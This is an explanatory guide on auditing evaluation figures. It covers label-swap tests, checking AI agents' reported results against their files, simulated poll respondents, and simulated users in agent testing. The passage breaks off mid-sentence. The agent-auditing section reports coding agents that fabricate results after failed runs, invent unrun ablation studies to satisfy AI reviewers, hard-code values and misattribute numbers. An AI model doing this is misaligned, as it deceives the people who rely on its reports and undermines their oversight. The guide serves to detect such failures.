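Asking the model to name the result it relied on makes its answer easier to check, but the result it names may not be the one it actually used. A better check is to change the labels and see whether the answer changes.

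### The label-swap test

This test adapts Zhang and colleagues' swap of track records. The team keeps the 84% and 71% figures fixed and swaps their entire labels. If the model uses the labels, its estimate for real customers should be close to 71% with the true labels and close to 84% with the swapped ones.

**1. Prepare the prompt.** The team replaces the yes-or-no question with "What percentage of real customers' problems does the agent solve?" It removes the corrected 70% and the reviewers' range of 65% to 77%, because either would reveal that the reviewers' figure was the lower one. It keeps the rest of the prompt, including the staff comments and the rule, because a model that uses a label in a short prompt may ignore it in a longer one.

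The prompt needs four versions, and the order of its lines needs to vary too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the sources' records shifted them by less than 1 point.

| Version | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, A | 84%, simulated | 71%, measured |
| True labels, B | 71%, measured | 84%, simulated |
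| Swapped labels, A | 84%, measured | 71%, simulated |
| Swapped labels, B | 71%, simulated | 84%, measured |

**3. The team asks many times.** It sends each request in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect it. It also repeats the test with other pairs of invented figures, in case the model responds oddly to these two. Ten pairs, four versions and five repeats make 200 requests.

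**4. Calculate the label effect.** For each pair of figures, the team averages the estimates over both line orders:

label effect = (average with swapped labels − average with true labels) ÷ (higher figure − lower figure)

Suppose the model's average estimate is 72% with the true labels and 83% with the swapped ones. The label effect is (83 − 72) ÷ (84 − 71), or 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model's estimate always equals the measured figure, and 0 means the labels make no difference on average. If the model gives the measured figure the same weight *w* in every version and the rest to the simulated figure, the label effect equals 2*w* − 1, so an effect of 0.85 means a weight of about 92% on the measured figure.

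**5. Check recognition separately.** In new conversations with the same four versions, the team asks which figure came from human reviewers.

| Outcome | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Effect near 1 | The labels control the estimate | Keep the prompt |
| Effect near 0, correct recognition | The model can read the labels but doesn't act on them | Make the rule more explicit, then test again; if that fails, remove the simulated figure |
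| Effect near 0, poor recognition | The labels are unclear to this model | Reword them |
| Effect below 0 | The simulated figure gets more weight than the measured one | Remove it, and check whether details such as a larger sample make it look stronger |
| Line order matters more than the labels | Position influences the estimate | Don't use this model for the decision unless a new prompt fixes the problem |

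*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar calculation. It compares how closely a model's estimates follow the same high and low numbers under two labels, one describing them as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and the other as coming from a "reliable reference source". According to the paper, a model that can already answer correctly may reasonably ignore the numbers under either label. That isn't a concern here, because no model has access to the support agent's true success rate.

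A high label effect shows that the whole label works, but not which part of it. The measured label mentions real conversations and human reviewers, and either could matter more than the word "measured". To test the word "simulated" alone, the team can compare two prompts that differ only in that word. It can also test whether the size of a known error matters by changing "10 points too high" to "1 point too high" while leaving the score uncorrected. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) similarly varies the stated accuracy of a predictor while keeping its advice the same.

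The swap can't detect the blanket scepticism that Pradhan and Goley describe, so the team also needs to give the model only the reviewers' 71%, once with the rule and once without it. The model's estimate should be about 71% both times. If adding the rule lowers the estimate to 60%, or leads the model to answer "unknown", the rule is also causing the model to discount good evidence.

Half of the test prompts contain false labels, so the team should mark the prompts as tests and store them separately from its real results. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even to a newer one. GPT-6 Sol responded far more strongly to the swapped records than GPT-5.4 did, but Qwen3.8-27B didn't respond at all, even though the older Qwen3.6-27B showed a 4-point response.

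## Checking results reported by AI agents

In the example so far, people ran the tests, so anyone on the support team could ask a colleague how she got a number. A team can also have an AI agent write the test code, run it and draft the report. If the agent reports a wrong number, the label beside it will probably be wrong too, because the agent writes both. A reviewer therefore has to compare the report with the files the agent left behind.

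The agent may have made up a number or reported a *misattributed number*, which it computed for a different experiment, metric or run.

### From a failed run to a finished report

Made-up values often follow a failed run. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code run experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of the ten, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments. In one case that the researchers traced through the logs, the agent couldn't get its experiment to run, so it generated and reported simulated results. It did this even when they had explicitly told it not to fabricate results.

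The count of eight comes from judge models, which make mistakes. But in a related analysis, human annotators checked the judges' evidence and found faked results in more than half of the ten papers from each of two research systems.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. In several tasks they saw the same sequence:

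1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, runs too slowly or doesn't settle on an answer.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent fills the output files using a simplified formula, fixed values or a fitted curve.
3. The files have the required format, so the work looks complete.

In one task, the agent wrote what looked like a full simulation of a quantum system, but the scripts that produced the figures never used it. They calculated the data from decay formulas with hard-coded constants, and several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

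The task instructions banned such values. Qiu and colleagues think agents lose track of early instructions during long runs. The best agent in the study scored 92% for delivering the required files but only 21% for the accuracy of its data, so checking that the files exist is a poor test of whether the agent did the work.

An agent can also make up results after the experiments are over. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. AI reviewers then comment on the draft. When a review pointed out too few ablation studies, which test how much each part of a method contributes, the writing agent often reported studies that it had never run. The review score went up because the reviewers read only the text and could not check whether the studies had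 been run.

The researchers added an instruction that included "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS", but the agent still tended to invent results unless it also had enough correct information about the real experiments. They therefore gave it structured summaries of every setting and outcome. The summaries helped more than the instruction, but at least two of the three final papers still described extra experiments that were never run. The invented experiments were in the analysis sections, which readers are less likely to check closely than the main results.

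The support team could cause the same problem by returning a draft with the comment "How does it do with angry customers?" An agent that can only edit text may answer with a made-up percentage. The team should treat the comment as a request for a new test, and let the agent change the report only when it has a result file to cite.

### Why some studies find less invention

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The study identifies five recurring failures, which include poor judgement about what is worth publishing but not inventing results.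 When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their existing findings.

A list of the main failures doesn't prove that the agents invented nothing, and two papers are too few to estimate a rate. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. It re-analyses a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote one follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each of the 135 submissions four times, giving 540 judgments. Only 21 submissions passed the judge's integrity check.

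Most of the failures came from mismatches between the paper and the work it described. The judge gave a failing mark on 52% of the criteria that compared the paper with the code, and on 38% of those about whether numbers were traceable. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge gave a failing mark on only 1% of the criteria about hard-coded values.

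The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain why some found more invention:

- **Models.** Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, while Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra failed none of the criteria that compared paper and code, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and six other agents failed 56% to 84%. But the agents also ran in different software, which may account for part of the gap. Age can't be the whole explanation either, since PRBench dates from 2026.
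- **Tasks.** PRBench required files with particular numbers in them. An agent whose simulation failed could produce a complete set of files only by filling them with something else. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had an open question, and could finish by reporting that an idea hadn't worked.
- **Oversight.** In Miyai and colleagues' system, the AI reviewers gave higher scores to drafts with invented studies. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also went through dozens of rounds of AI review, so criticism doesn't always lead to invention.

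Run length is another possible cause, since Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents forget instructions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found lower integrity scores in longer runs, but the link disappeared once they controlled for agent and task. The studies differed in models, tasks and oversight, so comparing them cannot show which matters most.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out what was wrong with individual numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were either settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as the value of something else, and six had no source in the files.

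So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, came from the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately picked more of some kinds of number than others, and after they adjusted for this the share was 81%, or about four in five. These are some of their examples:

| What went wrong | What the paper reported | What the files contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from another experiment |
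| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was competing with |
| Wrong average | A mean over three runs | The value from one run |
| Unrelated line | A cost 1.57 times as high | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

The new method's 0.9992 looks like a copying mistake, but the 1.57 may be a coincidence. An agent's files can contain many thousands of numbers, so a made-up value will often match one of them by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered 1,351 values to make them wrong, about 88% still matched a number in the files. The altered values were close to reported ones, so a completely invented number might match less often. Even so, some of the 47 "wrong source" numbers may have been invented and matched by chance. The researchers say that only a few matched unrelated lines, but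 they don't give a count for each pattern.

Four in five is therefore the share of unsupported numbers whose value appears somewhere in the files. The agents may have computed and then misplaced a smaller share. The six numbers with no source weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or copied it from an earlier publication.

### Checking the context as well as the value

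Automatically searching the files for a reported number can't catch a misattributed number, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Their own checker asks whether the number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with its context, meaning the nearby words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
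2. It looks for values that round to the same number in result files and logs. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number in the agent's own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how well the words around each match, including the file name, fit the context in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, which are slightly different values in the same context. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
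5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score in step 3 is:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the context in the paper has six meaningful words, the entry in the file has four, and they share three. Together, the two contexts contain seven different words, and the score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 6), or 0.46. If they shared only one word, they would contain nine different words and the score would be 1 ÷ √(9 × 6), or 0.14, which is still just enough to pass.

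One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the reported value. The 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 entries, but the best match scored only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify that value.

The context score and the decoys catch different errors. Among the hand-labelled numbers, adding the context score raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise it further and made the checker miss more good numbers, but they cut wrong certifications of deliberately altered values from 18.9% to 1.3%. A team could leave the decoys out if it is worried mainly about copying mistakes, but should keep them if it is worried about invented numbers.

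### What passing and failing mean

The full checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers in the sample (40%), and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). The researchers had deliberately oversampled numbers that the checker could certify, and they estimate that it would certify about 23% of all the results in such papers.

Most of the 77% of numbers that the checker didn't certify are probably correct. Of the 126 uncertified numbers that were labelled, 80 were traceable. The checker often missed these because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the context, or because a vaguely named entry elsewhere scored higher. A reviewer who rejected every uncertified number would be wrong more often than right, so "not verified" should mean that a person still has to check the number.

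A language model can help people decide which numbers to check first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the human annotators saw. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

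These results come from one benchmark, and the two annotators belonged to the research team. The checker also needs machine-readable result files. An agent that saves its results under clear names will do better than one that saves them as `output_3`, even if both report honestly.

Passing the check shows only that the files support the number, and the experiment may still be faulty. Miyai and colleagues' system wrote code to tell familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. Each test batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, and the code adjusted each image using statistics from its whole batch. Those statistics partly revealed which kind the batch contained, so the method scored better than it should have, and a checker could still trace that score perfectly.

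### Tracing a number from the report to the run

Some errors are easier to prevent than to find. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values into reports directly from result files instead of retyping them. They didn't test this, but Miyai and colleagues found that converting results into tables automatically greatly reduced copying errors. The team should also accept "this run failed" as finished work, and ban silent fallbacks in the agent's tools.

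When the draft arrives, a reviewer can work through these steps:

1. Save a copy of the agent's working folder, including the logs, before anyone edits the report.
2. List every number that could change the decision, and add a random selection of the others.
3. For each number, write down what the report claims it is, including the metric, the version tested, the kind of cases and the number of runs.
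4. Find an entry in a result file that matches the whole description.
5. Recalculate any average or difference from the separate runs.
6. Check in the logs and code that each run finished and used the intended data.
7. Mark the number as supported, wrong source, not found or not yet checked.

The random selection in step 2 matters because an agent can get its headline numbers right and be careless elsewhere. The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly after examining only a few numbers in each paper, but the checker could certify just 14% of that agent's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat carelessness as only one possible explanation, because the checker also fails to certify many good numbers.

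Steps 4 to 6 take the most time, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's record of its own work may miss failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a model to find failures in 50 research runs that experts had labelled. A model that read the transcript once found 63.5% of the failures. An agent that could open every file and run the code, and that followed a detailed checklist, found 80.7%.

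In the following invented case, a coding agent tests version 2 of the support agent on 250 stored refund enquiries. It does this three times, and a judge model grades the replies. The draft report states: "Averaged over three runs, version 2 solved 86.4% of refund enquiries." The reviewer searches the result files for 0.864 and finds it in three places. She then looks up the other two refund results for version 2:

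| File | What the value describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `version2/run1/summary.json` | Refund replies the judge passed | 0.812 |
| `version2/run2/summary.json` | Refund replies the judge passed | 0.828 |
| `version2/run3/summary.json` | Refund replies the judge passed | 0.864 |
| `version1/run2/summary.json` | Delivery replies the judge passed | 0.864 |
| `version2/run1/timing.log` | Average seconds per reply | 0.864 |

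The 86.4% is the result of run 3 alone, the best of three runs that averaged 83.5%. An automatic checker might well have certified the 86.4%, because the entry for run 3 has that value and many of the right words.

The reviewer then opens the logs and finds that the order database refused the connection in run 2. The code shows that the agent's script then marked replies as passed or failed at random, with an 83% chance of a pass. The 0.828 is therefore a placeholder, and the 83.5% is also wrong.

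That leaves runs 1 and 3, in which the judge passed 203 and 216 of the 250 replies, or 419 out of 500 (83.8%). She marks the original number "wrong source", asks for run 2 again, and changes the sentence to: "A judge model passed 83.8% of version 2's replies to 250 refund enquiries, averaged over two runs. A third run failed."

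## Simulated people in polls and product tests

The support team's 84% matches the logs, so it would pass a reviewer's check of the files, even though no customer took part in the test. Some polling companies now sell results of the same kind. In *silicon sampling*, language models answer survey questions while playing people with given traits, such as age, income and home state. In March 2026, news coverage presented one such result as the opinion of Americans.

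### How a simulation became a poll

Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas, commissioned research from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates populations, when it was starting a campaign to reduce deaths from pregnancy and childbirth. Its press release of 19 March, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), called the research a poll and announced that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem. At the foot of the release, Heartland Forward described Aaru's method as a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults".

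The release was therefore only weakly labelled. "Simulation-based" is accurate, but "surveying general-population adults" describes what an ordinary pollster does. A reader who had never heard of Aaru could reasonably assume that the company had surveyed people and then done some statistical modelling.

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a summary of results, stated that nearly 60% of respondents report complications during pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. It explained at the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. A model can at least try to predict opinions, but simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives to report on. The figure still looks like a count of people's actual experiences, and a hospital might plan services around it.

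Axios, a US news site, covered the campaign the same day. According to Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling and forecasting newsletter, the story cited Aaru's findings that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses" without mentioning that the "people" were language models. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that critics objected, partly because of the missing label. The corrected Axios story (*Olivia Walton*, 2026) describes Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and has an editor's note about the change.

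The correction rightly put the label in the same sentence as the finding. But the sentence still presents the result as what a majority of people think, and some readers will assume that Aaru used AI to analyse real answers. The "majority" was 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so a small error could turn either into a minority. Heartland Forward had also described physicians and nurses in general as trusted messengers, which isn't quite the same as people trusting their own physicians and nurses.

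Twelve days later, a local story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated the 88% and attributed it to the think tank, with no mention of a simulation. The label had by then appeared and disappeared several times:

| Where the finding appeared | What readers learned about the method |
|---|---|
| Press release, main text | It was a "poll" |
| Press release, foot | It was "simulation-based" but also involved "surveying" adults |
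| Summary of results, end | Aaru simulated thousands of individuals |
| First Axios story, original version | Aaru produced the findings |
| First Axios story, corrected | Aaru is an AI simulation research firm |
| Local Axios story | Nothing |
| Heartland Forward's web page in July | It was a "new national poll" |

The last row comes from Heartland Forward's *maternal health poll key findings*. The sponsor kept its own wording after one news story was corrected, and in August the press release still had its label at the bottom.

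The same campaign later paid for a poll of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that the poll reached 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points. It found that 88% of voters support more specialist care and telehealth for high-risk pregnancies in rural or underserved areas. This doesn't confirm Aaru's 88%, because the questions were different. But anyone who searches for the campaign and "88%" can now find two figures that look the same, only one of which came from asking people.

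### Adding simulated people to real ones

Around the time of the Axios story, the Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. Silver Bulletin notes that even a co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences, didn't think this approach was easy to defend.

The agents made up almost a quarter of the 487 "respondents". If 50% of the people and 70% of the agents supported a policy, the combined result would be about 55%, which wouldn't show that the people were evenly split. Counting the agents also makes the poll look more precise. The usual formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of 5.1 points for 373 respondents and 4.4 points for 487, but the pollster interviewed only 373 people. It is better to report the 373 people's answers as the result and show the agents' answers separately.

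Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that researchers have a well-established framework for using simulated respondents to increase the statistical power of a survey of real people. The support team did something similar when it used its reviewers' verdicts to correct the judge model. Using such a framework is sounder than simply adding simulated respondents to the sample, which lets their errors into the result.

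FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, decided to exclude polls whose responses are partly or wholly simulated. Its first reason, given in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), is that a poll measures opinion by asking people, while a simulation predicts what they would say. This objection would still apply if the predictions were perfect.

The second reason is that averaging helps when polls make different mistakes, but it can't remove an error they all share. If ten independent polls are each typically off by 3 points, their average will typically be off by about 1 point. But if ten simulations share an error of 7 points because they rely on similar language models, their average is still off by 7. FiftyPlusOne also warns of a loop in which pollsters build simulations from earlier polls, and those simulations then enter the averages that people use to judge opinion.

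Because FiftyPlusOne excludes every mixture, it will also reject some well-corrected ones. That seems reasonable for an aggregator, which would otherwise have to check the statistics behind each mixture. A company that runs its own survey and holds all the data has less reason to be so strict.

### Polls that somebody invented

In August 2026 an unknown group called Median Strategies published at least three election polls and then admitted that they were fake. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*, one gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, which David Crowley won by half a point. Another put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger.

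*What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bass's campaign shared the poll result as evidence of momentum and that the California Post covered it. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of a post about the poll. Median Strategies called the exercise a "short-term social experiment".

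*This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a *New York Times* essay by Weatherby and Recht, described Aaru's findings as "made up" too. The phrase blurs the distinction between poorly disclosed simulation and deception. Aaru ran a model and Heartland Forward disclosed it, though poorly, so a better label would have corrected readers' misunderstanding. Median Strategies wanted people to believe it had interviewed voters, so a labelling rule would not have stopped it.

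A poll can come with full documentation and still be fake. In 2010 the blog Daily Kos said that polling by its supplier, Research 2000, was fraudulent. Traugott (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Polls*, writes that the firm's releases had included a section on methods and a sample questionnaire.

Disclosure rules did help the aggregators that insisted on them. Peoples and colleagues report that the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne asked Median Strategies for missing details, got no reply and left its polls out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, wanted to know where the firm got its list of voters and which company supplied part of the sample. She admits that a better-prepared faker could have given her plausible answers. An aggregator would need evidence from someone else to catch such a faker, such as confirmation from the company that supposedly carried out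 the interviews.

### How accurate simulated respondents are

The most detailed recent test comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulations do badly. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe four experiments, the last of which was an attempt to build the best simulation they could:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census data, each with a real person's age, education, income and location.
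2. They used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and news habits.
3. They gave each profile to the language model GPT-5.4 and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.
4. They weighted the answers to match the population and compared them with the answers in Verasight's own surveys.

The simulated percentages were off by 6.6 points on average, but the error varied greatly between questions:

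| Question or group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| The federal budget | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points |
| All 16 questions, independents | 10.4 points |
| All 16 questions, Republicans | 11.7 points |
| All 16 questions, Democrats | 13.8 points |

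On the first two questions, the simulation did almost as well as a repeat poll of 1,000 people would have. Pollsters ask those questions constantly, and the answers depend mostly on party loyalty. The simulation did much worse on Venezuela, where events had happened after GPT-5.4 was trained. Its success on approval ratings is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new questions, which are usually the kind people pay to have answered.

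The overall error was smaller than the errors within each party because those errors partly cancelled out. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. A simulation that gives 76% and 24% is wrong by 14 points for each party, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. Morris and colleagues found this pattern, with simulated Democrats and Republicans both too close to an even split. A customer who checks only the total could rely on a breakdown that is badly wrong.

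Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so the "thousands of individuals" in Heartland Forward's summary are not a sign of accuracy.

Verasight compared the simulation with its own panel, which also has errors, and didn't test Aaru's system. The quality of a simulation depends heavily on how it is built. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* cites a study by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, not yet peer-reviewed, in which a few design choices greatly changed how well simulated samples matched human data. Aaru's error on doctors and nurses could be smaller than 6.6 points. But an error of that size would be enough to turn 52.6% into 46%, so the claim about "a majority" needed evidence that neither the release nor the summary supplied.

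In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says other studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans' views less well than Democrats' and understate disagreement. Pew's work also depends on interviewing people, so it may have an interest in this conclusion, but FiftyPlusOne cites academic work with similar results. In one paper from February 2026, every model overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris in 2024.

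### The case for simulating people

Conventional polls also have problems. Morris and colleagues note that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans agree to an interview when a pollster calls or texts, so pollsters rely on statistical adjustments to make their samples resemble the public. Interviewing people is slow and expensive. Cameron Fink, Aaru's co-founder, claims that the company's simulations are faster, cheaper and more accurate than traditional polls, and Silver Bulletin accepts the first two claims.

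Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, makes a more modest case. He told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulations are different tools for different jobs. His company might start with data on 5,000 real people and predict how they would answer another question. He doesn't expect this to beat asking people how they will vote, but thinks it could help a campaign estimate who will turn out.

Warner also argues that academics' failures don't show what a company can achieve with more money and effort. In a comparison he shared, his system, which averages predictions from several models and prompts, did better than a method from a recent academic paper. His argument is a fair objection to treating Verasight's 6.6 points as a limit for every system. But a buyer needs evidence about the particular system and question, and a comparison chosen by the seller is weak evidence.

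There is also little evidence for Aaru's claim to be more accurate than polls. On 2 November 2024, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidential election, compared with 48.2% in Silver Bulletin's forecast. The two forecasts were too close for her defeat to show much about which was more accurate. Silver Bulletin also mentions a report by Aaru and the consultancy EY with two cases in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark, but Aaru hadn't published those predictions in advance.

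Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center argue that simulations can keep up with current events if each agent first reads the news that a person of its type would see. This would address the problem with Venezuela if it worked, but Verasight found that adding live news didn't improve its results. Its results on recent events did improve when it asked a model to research the likely national answer and adjusted the simulated people towards it.

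Simulations are also useful where a poll would be awkward. Key describes companies using them to test ideas that they don't want to leak, and suggests that a government might do the same before a budget. A mistake at this stage may do little harm if somebody asks real people before the final decision.

Joseph Wright, who co-founded a simulation start-up, complained to Key that the word "synthetic" suggests something fake. He hopes that simulations will become as normal as the weather forecast. "Simulated" avoids that suggestion and describes the method better. But people know that a weather forecast is a prediction, and they can check it the next day. Heartland Forward presented its 88% as an observation, and readers had no later outcome to check it against.

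### What pollsters now have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its rules in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), "poll", "survey" and similar terms imply that the data come mainly from people, and researchers should not use these terms for data created by AI. The *Proposed Code for member review* (2026) already contained the rule in March, so the change wasn't simply a reaction to the Axios story.

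The rule about wording probably matters more than the disclosure requirements. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation on the same page as its findings, but it also wrote "poll" at the top. If it had not been allowed to use that word, a journalist would have had to ask what kind of research this was.

Researchers who use simulated respondents must also disclose:

- how they generated the responses
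- how many responses came from people
- what AI did in the study, and how people supervised or validated it
- the limitations of the AI tools

If a sample combines people and AI, the description must make clear that not all participants were human. The Public Sentiment Institute would have to report the number of people, 373, separately. It is less clear whether it could call the mixture a poll, because AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) applies the ban to "AI-generated data alone", and most of this sample was human.

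The Code also requires researchers to try to correct misrepresentations of their data after publication, including those by clients, in a public forum similar to the one where they appeared. This would help with cases like the local Axios story, if the researcher finds out about them. But think tanks and news sites, unlike AAPOR's members, haven't signed up to the Code.

An AAPOR task force recommended when to use simulated respondents and how to disclose their use. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly serious risks when researchers use simulated respondents for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots or exploratory work. A pretest might, for example, reveal that a question is confusing before the pollster pays to ask 1,000 people.

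Companies should also consider the people whose data they use to build a simulation. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, the US market-research body, warns that participants may not expect their answers to be used to create simulated respondents, and asks researchers to cover such uses in their consent wording. The support team would face the same consent issue if it built simulated customers from old support conversations.

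### Simulated users in tests of AI agents

Aaru's simulated people answer questions, while the support team's simulated customers have to hold a conversation, react to mistakes and decide when they are satisfied. Each of these is another thing they can do differently from real customers.

The 9-point variation that Seshadri and colleagues found on τ-bench came from running the same agent on 115 shop tasks with four different simulating models:

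| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A difference that large could put the support team's 84% below the 80% threshold. The team's figure may be even more sensitive, because its simulated customers also decide whether their problems are solved, whereas τ-bench uses an automatic check.

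To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, from never to always, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the simulated polls. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users. On the tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, its success rate with people was only 39.0%.

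Part of this pattern may be due to chance. A task that the agent normally completes one time in five has about a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row, and would then look easier in any second test. The comparison between groups of people is less open to this objection because every group faced the same pool of tasks.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real results, averaged across the difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Simulated customers who all write in much the same way would not reveal these differences.

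Simulated users can also mislead engineers about which faults to fix. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or left something out. A team that saw only the simulated failures might focus on the agent's own mistakes and neglect how it handles confused customers.

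Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people and describe ways in which simulated customers are easier to serve. Many give a name, email address and order number in the first message, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Real customers were also more likely to complain about a mistake, while simulated ones tended to try another approach.

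Asking a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it a better substitute for one. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real users. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average gap in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with instructions to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for some groups.

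The support team can't correct its 84% by subtracting a standard amount either. The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but worse with four models specially trained to imitate users. The researchers think those four had trouble following the task instructions. Using several simulators would show how much the result depends on the choice of model. But even if they all gave about 84%, they could share the same error, and the team would need to test with real customers to find out.

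Both studies used shopping or travel tasks and people playing a part, so their numbers don't transfer directly to the support company.

### A disclosure for the 84% and a headline for a simulated poll

The support team could publish its result like this:

> **This 84% comes from a simulation with no real customers.** A language model (name and version) played the customer in 1,000 test conversations and marked 840 problems as solved. Nobody has compared its behaviour or verdicts with those of real customers, and we have not repeated the test with another model playing the customer. This result can be used to find crashes and reject clearly worse versions of the agent, but not to predict how many customers the agent will help.

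The same file should contain the instructions given to the simulated customers, including any details about their language, age or country. If the team repeats the test with two other models and gets 78% and 86%, it should replace the statement that it hasn't repeated the test with those figures.

A news site has less space. For Heartland Forward's finding, it could write:

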